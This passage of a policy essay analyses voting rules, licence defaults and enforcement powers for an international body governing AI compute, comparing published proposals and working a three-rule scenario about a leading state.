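The majority that passed the 1982 seabed treaty set a precedent for forced sharing by requiring mining companies to sell their technology to the International Seabed Authority's own mining company. The Group of 77 has more than 130 members, enough for a two-thirds majority in a body of 193 states if they all voted together, but on most contested subjects they do not.

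Whether forced sharing counts as capture depends on the body's purpose. Aarne and Petrie describe a mutual veto as a way for lagging states to negotiate slower development or a share of the technology. That bargaining would be part of the design if members created the body to preserve the balance of power. If they created it only to prevent catastrophes, a majority that blocked a safe training run until it received a copy of the model would have captured the body.

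A rival could organize the coalition, which might not need a majority. If a permit takes 129 votes, any 65 states can deny it by voting no or staying away. The rival could seek these states among those that have little AI industry and would lose little if the permit were denied. In disputes over whaling and shipping, governments used aid and threats to seek votes from states with a small stake in the issue.

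The dominant state could recruit votes too, and it would probably have more to offer. Cheap access to its AI models might be worth far more to a poor country than a fishing harbour. Equal votes would make it harder for one state to control a compute body, but if most members relied on the dominant state for computing services, they might approve whatever it asked for.

### Equal votes and weighted votes

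MacAskill and Hadshar reject one-country-one-vote, partly because it gives people in small countries so much more influence. They write that about 100 smaller countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. That count looks too high, because a country would need a population below about 3.4 million to reach that ratio, and only about 60 UN members are that small. Still, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would have more than 30,000 times the American voting power per person.

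They also argue that the United States would not accept global democratic control, and that pressing for it might lead the country to build AGI alone. They are reluctant to give authoritarian governments much formal power. They think most of the benefit comes from the first step away from one ruler, because going from one person to a coalition representing 100 million people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while going from that coalition to the whole world multiplies it by only about 80.

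These arguments do not all support the same rule. Concern about voting power per person would favour votes in proportion to population, and Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, puts the American share of world population at 4.2 percent. MacAskill and Hadshar reject votes by population because advanced AI might let a country seize power by rapidly increasing its population. Fixing the shares in advance would prevent that, but it would not justify the 52 percent that MacAskill's proposal gives the United States, about twelve times its share of the population.

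The case for 52 percent is therefore almost entirely that the United States would refuse anything less. According to a footnote in the proposal, published by Forethought, the arrangement underrepresents most of humanity but is perhaps the best feasible option. This is a serious argument, because a body can do little to restrain a leading state that never joins. The seabed majority made a similar concession in 1994 to bring in the industrial powers, but the United States still did not join.

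The proposal leaves one state dominant, which its safeguards are supposed to prevent. For ordinary decisions, only one government would have to go wrong, and in MacAskill and Hadshar's own model the chance of an attempted autocracy is then 20 percent. The treaty text Forethought published also requires two-thirds of the votes for enforcement, so if the United States broke the agreement, its partners could not vote to enforce it without American support.

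A majority or a dominant state would gain far more by capturing a body that builds AGI itself than by capturing one that only limits what others do with chips. MacAskill and Hadshar think the first AGI project might become a world government in practice, because its board would decide what the AI obeys. Equal votes are therefore easier to defend for a body that only issues permits.

### Power to permit and power to forbid

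A treaty could ban large training runs unless members vote to permit them, or allow them unless members vote to forbid them. If a vote needs a simple majority of all members, the two rules work nearly the same way, except that absent states count against the side that needs the vote. If it needs two-thirds, the default largely decides the outcome, because just over a third of members can keep it in place.

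| Rule for training runs | States needed | Simple majority of all 193 | Two-thirds of all 193 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned unless permitted | To let a run start | 97 | 129 |
| Banned unless permitted | To stop it | 97 | 65 |
| Allowed unless forbidden | To let a run start | 97 | 65 |
| Allowed unless forbidden | To stop it | 97 | 129 |

A compute body would restrain a dominant state better if training runs needed its permission than if it could only forbid them. If forbidding a run takes 129 votes, the leading state can go ahead with the support of 64 other members, whereas if permission takes 129 votes, it has to win over most of the membership. Requiring permission also limits the damage if a hostile coalition takes over the body, because the coalition could block the leading state's next model but its existing models and data centres would keep working.

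A power to disable data centres is much more dangerous in the wrong hands than a power to approve training, because hospitals, banks and power companies might depend on the data centres by the time a majority wanted to disable them. Yet designers often combine the two. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements. Four include prior approval of training by an authority, four include kill switches, and three include both.

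The engineering also makes the two powers hard to separate. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, explains that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that are shielded, offline and in unknown places. His off-switch therefore works by expiry, like the rule updates that Aarne and Petrie propose. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) likewise describes expiring licences as a "pause button" that an international body could press by refusing to renew them.

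If each renewal needs a vote, the power to license data centres also becomes a power to close them. Members who lack the 129 votes needed to close a data centre outright could close it with 65 by declining to renew its licence.

### When members cannot agree

Expiring licences also make absences dangerous. If turnout were as low as in the General Assembly's vote on its AI panel, a renewal that needed two-thirds of all members would fail, and the chips would stop working even though almost no members opposed renewal.

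Members could avoid this by setting different defaults for different kinds of decisions. New training runs above a certain size could remain banned until members approve them, while existing services could continue until members vote to stop them. This would work only if the chips could distinguish new training from the use of old models, which Aarne and Petrie expect to be hard in early versions.

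Scher and colleagues also use more than one default for deadlock, although only the United States and China would vote at first. Medium-sized training runs need written approval from inspectors representing both countries, so a disagreement stops the run. A disagreement over the general rules leaves them unchanged. In an emergency, the head of the technical body can tighten a limit at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both governments approve it, even if the danger remains.

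A body with equal votes could copy the emergency power by letting its officials suspend a suspicious run for thirty days while members assembled a majority. That would be quicker than calling 193 governments to a vote, but it would give anyone trying to capture the body more reason to influence the choice of its chief official.

### Who has the machines

Someone would have to carry out a vote to disable a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten consider complete shutdown a reliable last resort because all the monitored chips would sit in known facilities where the operator could cut the power from one point. But they assess only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty obstacles. The operator would be working in the outvoted state, subject to its laws and police.

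Locks inside the chips would help, since a government could seize the building and still lack authorization to use the chips in it. Petrie proposes thousands of separate locks in each chip. But he designed them mainly against a well-funded private group working in secret, and considers it a more ambitious goal to defend against a state that openly tries to unlock chips it holds. He also leaves open who would decide on authorization. Both issues would matter most in a dispute with the leading state.

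The host state might also have chips that the body does not know about. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI had located facilities containing 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites, so inspectors and intelligence agencies should find many more. But satellites may miss data centres that use less than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing, a state could obey the order at its largest sites and carry on at smaller ones.

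Spreading the machines among several countries would reduce any single host's power. Bostrom suggests this for a company developing AGI, partly to make it harder for a government to take the company over. If the United States broke its promises, other governments could seize the data centres on their own territory as a last resort. But any of them could also do this when the United States had done nothing wrong.

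In another footnote to his proposal, MacAskill concedes that the United States might refuse shared kill switches, and he offers a milder version in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. If the United States owned half the chips and its eight partners destroyed all of theirs, the project would lose half its capacity and the United States would own everything left. That would slow the project, but it might not stop a government already close to AGI.

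A state that makes its own chips could also leave gradually by producing new ones without locks. Aarne and Petrie point out that this would give others time to react, and that no state yet has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips. For now, dependence on foreign suppliers may restrain an outvoted host more than the vote would. The Netherlands could refuse on its own to supply the machines that make advanced chips, whatever the other members decided.

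### Decisions that cannot be undone

One reason to require a high threshold for approving a training run is that members can approve a safe run the month after refusing it, but may not be able to reverse the result of a dangerous one. Scher and colleagues argue that governments have to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards they would have to control how people use it as well as how they train new ones. They also argue that a misaligned superintelligence might leave nobody able to correct the mistake.

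But if members refuse one state's training run while a rival trains in secret, the rival may gain a lead that a later vote cannot reverse. People would also go without whatever the refused model could have done, such as speeding up medical research. Scher and colleagues accept these losses because they consider the risk of extinction much worse. A government that thinks the risk is small would reasonably set a lower threshold for approval.

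Some orders to disable data centres are easier to reverse than others. Members could restore power after a week, though they could not repair everything the outage had damaged. Replacing destroyed chips could take years. The voting rules could therefore require a simple majority to suspend a training run, two-thirds to close a data centre, and a larger majority to destroy one. The leading state would still have to trust that a suspension was temporary.

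### One scenario under three rules

Suppose that 193 states have equal votes in a compute body, and that one of them, A, leads in AI and hosts most of the largest data centres. The body could use one of three voting rules. The first requires a simple majority of all members, or 97 votes. The second requires two-thirds, or 129. The third requires two-thirds plus the approval of three major states, A and its rivals B and C.

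A asks permission for a training run much larger than any before it. A has lobbied hard, and 105 states vote yes, 70 vote no and 18 stay away. The request passes under the first rule but falls 24 votes short under the second. It also fails under the third, where B or C could have blocked it even if A had won the missing votes.

A year later, many members accuse A of training a forbidden model and propose disabling its data centres. The vote is 135 to 40 in favour, with 18 members staying away. The proposal passes under the first two rules but fails under the third, because A refuses to approve it.

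Whether a rule has worked depends on facts that the members may not know when they vote.

| What is true | Simple majority | Two-thirds | Two-thirds plus approval by A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's run is dangerous | **Fails:** the run goes ahead | The run stops | The run stops |
| A's run is safe | The run goes ahead | **Fails:** the run stops | **Fails:** the run stops |
| A really has broken the rules | Members order a shutdown | Members order a shutdown | **Fails:** A blocks the order |
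| B has organized a false accusation | **Fails:** members order a shutdown | **Fails:** members order a shutdown | A blocks the order |

Each rule gives the wrong result in two of the four situations, though different vote totals would change some of the results. With only 110 votes for the shutdown, for example, the two-thirds rule would have protected A from the false accusation, but also from a true one.

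If the main fear is an irreversible accident, wrongly stopping a safe run is the least harmful mistake, which favours the second or third rule for permits. For shutdowns, members have to choose between trusting the majority and trusting A. They could reduce the risk of a false accusation by allowing the vote only after inspectors had found a breach. The OPCW has a similar rule: its investigators can take up a case only after another team has found that someone probably used chemical weapons. B would then have to deceive or corrupt the inspectors as well as win the votes.

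A shutdown order would still have to be carried out on machines in A's territory. If A refused, the members who had won the vote could respond only with sanctions, a cutoff of chip supplies, or force. In practice, A might have nearly as much protection under the first two rules as under the third.

This would change if A's chips ran on licences that expired every month and the same rules applied to renewal. The 135 states that voted against A could withhold their votes, leaving at most 58 for renewal, and the chips would stop under all three rules. Under the third rule B could stop them alone, so the approval requirement that protected A from a shutdown order would give its rival control over its data centres. If one major state's signature were enough, as Aarne and Petrie suggest, A could sign for itself, and even the other 192 members together could not switch off its chips by refusing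 a licence.
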